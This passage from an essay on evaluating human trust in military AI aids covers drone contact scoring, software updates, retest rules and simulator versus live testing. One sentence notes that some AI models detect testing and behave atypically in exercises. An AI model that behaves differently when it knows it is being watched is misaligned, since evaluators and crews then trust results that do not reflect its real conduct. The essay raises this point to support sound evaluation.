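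If the pattern is real, a crew could give the AI the same trust rating in the simulator and in the field but check its work much more in one than in the other. An evaluator therefore can't rely on matching ratings to predict how much a crew will check the AI's work in the field. The experiment also doesn't show the effect of stakes, since participants in both groups stood to earn $10 to $15.

### When the AI changes

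A calibration result applies to one version of the AI. In the earlier jamming example, Pilot B accepted the drones' scores in clear conditions but used her own judgement under jamming, where it was right 70% of the time. Suppose the developers retrain the software on data from jammed missions without telling her.

| | Clear | Jammed | Average | AI alone, out of 40 | Pilot B with the AI, out of 40 |
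|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 95% | 55% | 75% | 30 | 33 |
| New version | 65% | 95% | 80% | 32 | 27 |

The AI has improved by 5 points on average, but the team now gets six fewer contacts right. The team does worse than the AI alone and slightly worse than the pilot alone, who gets 28 right. She needs to know that the AI now makes its errors on different contacts, so telling her the new average wouldn't help.

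A new kind of error can have the same effect without any update. If the enemy starts using a decoy that the drones have never encountered, the software's accuracy falls, and the pilot's past experience doesn't help her judge when to doubt it. Some AI models can also detect when someone is testing them, so their behaviour in an exercise may not be typical.

Software updates can come quickly. At a roundtable covered by Military Times, Kendall described a flight in an F-16 that AI had been adapted to fly. The testers collected data in the air, ran a million simulations, adjusted the software overnight and flew again the next day. On that schedule, a calibration study could be out of date before anyone had analysed its data.

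Retesting crews after every change is therefore impractical, and often unnecessary. Wagner proposes annual tests for evacuation robots, like those done on other emergency equipment. Annual testing is a sensible way to catch gradual changes, such as new walls in a building, but it will miss an update installed the day after the test.

It makes more sense for the evaluator to start with the software, by running the old and new versions on the same recorded missions without a crew and looking for contacts where the answer changed. Suppose the old version gets 900 of 1,000 contacts right and the new one gets 920. The developers may have fixed 20 errors and changed nothing else, or they may have fixed 80 and introduced 60 new ones. If nearly all of those 60 are small boats at night, and crews have learned to accept the scores for such contacts, the old calibration result no longer holds.

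A new test with crews is worth its cost when:

- accuracy has changed by more than the original study's tolerance in any condition that crews treat differently
- new errors are concentrated in cases that crews usually accept without checking
- the display has changed, because crews may have been using its details to judge when the AI was right
- commanders give the AI a new task or more authority

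After the AI enters service, a simple rule can catch changes that nobody anticipated. For an AI that was right 90% of the time in the exercise, the evaluator could check each block of 50 contacts whose identity later became known, and order a retest if the AI got 10 or more wrong. If the AI is still 90% accurate, the rule gives a false alarm in about 2% of blocks. If accuracy has fallen to 75%, the rule detects the fall in about 84% of blocks. Its weakness is that the contacts whose identity crews learn in a war won't be a random sample.

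Retests can sometimes be built into existing exercises. MeriTalk reports that when the Air Force flew its new drones at Creech Air Force Base in 2026, its operational testers observed an exercise the drone unit was running anyway. They were following a new process for collecting data early enough to inform fielding decisions. Evaluators could add a short set of scored decisions to such exercises after each major update.

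### What the services expect from training

In September 2026, the trade press treated airmen's trust as something the Air Force's plans depend on. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. Comfort is a risky goal for training, though, because people can become comfortable with an AI they should distrust.

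*'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) covers a panel on defence against drones. Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of Epirus, argued there that an airman's trust in a system is crucial when an attack leaves only seconds to respond. Hiatt was promoting anti-drone weapons and wasn't speaking for the Air Force, but he is right that time matters. An operator with a few seconds can't check anything, so she will act on the expectations she brought from training. If she trained on missions that gave her time to check and correct those expectations, nobody will know what she does without that time.

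The services are also teaching AI more generally. In Military Times' *Air Force experimenting with using AI for promotion boards* (2026), the Air Force's senior enlisted leader, David Wolfe, describes training meant to bring everyone to "a baseline of AI literacy". Such training may teach airmen to expect errors, but only using a particular drone, or a good simulation of it, can teach them how accurate that drone is under jamming.

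According to Military Times' *‘Let the AI do it’* (2026), Kendall wants intensive simulation to monitor how well operators use AI, what they decide and whether their interventions were necessary. An unnecessary intervention is a form of underreliance. Simulators are unusually useful for identifying one because an evaluator can restart the mission from the moment the operator stepped in and see what happens when the AI is left alone, which is impossible in a live mission.

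### The case for simulation

Simulation is often the only safe way to observe how people handle a rare and dangerous failure. For example, it can test how quickly an operator notices that an armed drone is attacking its own side. Dallas and colleagues cite a study by Adami and colleagues of people learning to operate construction robots. Those who trained in virtual reality faced failures that would have been too dangerous to stage physically. They had better situation awareness and monitored the robot more carefully than people who trained on the real machine.

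Failures also happen in live events, but researchers cannot control when they occur. In one of Mezzacappa and colleagues' live-fire events, each of three groups of soldiers was supposed to see a drone succeed at a different rate. The event ended when all three drones had broken.

Defenders of simulation can also argue that its comparisons carry over to real missions even if its numbers do not. Kendall reports that in simulated battles, pilots with drone wingmen beat pilots without them and lose no crewed fighters. The absence of losses depends heavily on how well the simulated enemy fights, but the advantage of having wingmen could hold against a much better enemy. Similarly, if pilots accept 40% of wrong scores with one display and 25% with another, both rates might be 20 points higher in combat and the second display would still be the better choice.

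A study with simulated people provides some support for this. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) compared a computer model with a meta-analysis of human-robot studies. The model ranked eight kinds of influence on trust in nearly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.83) but got the size right for only four. It also produced its highest trust in the scenario with an unreliable robot, where the team had the lowest task success, so I would not rely on it for much more than the ordering.

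The evacuation research is a better test, because real people took part in both the simulated and physical versions, and its results are mixed. When Wagner's group asked which robot design gave the clearest directions, people gave much the same answers whether they saw a virtual robot, a video or the physical robot. But the effect of a robot's earlier mistake disappeared in the staged fire. The advantage of using one robot over several may also have reversed. In simulation, people evacuated faster when one robot led them all the way than when several directed them in turn, but Nayyar and colleagues found that physical evacuations took less time with a multi-robot approach.

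These are a handful of studies from one line of research, but they suggest that comparisons of what people understand carry over more easily than comparisons of what they do under threat. An evaluator who plans to choose between two displays on simulator evidence can first try both with a few crews on the live range to see whether the same one does better. Six crews are too few to measure the size of the difference, but if five of them do better with the display that did worse in the simulator, she should find out why before anyone buys the one that did better there.
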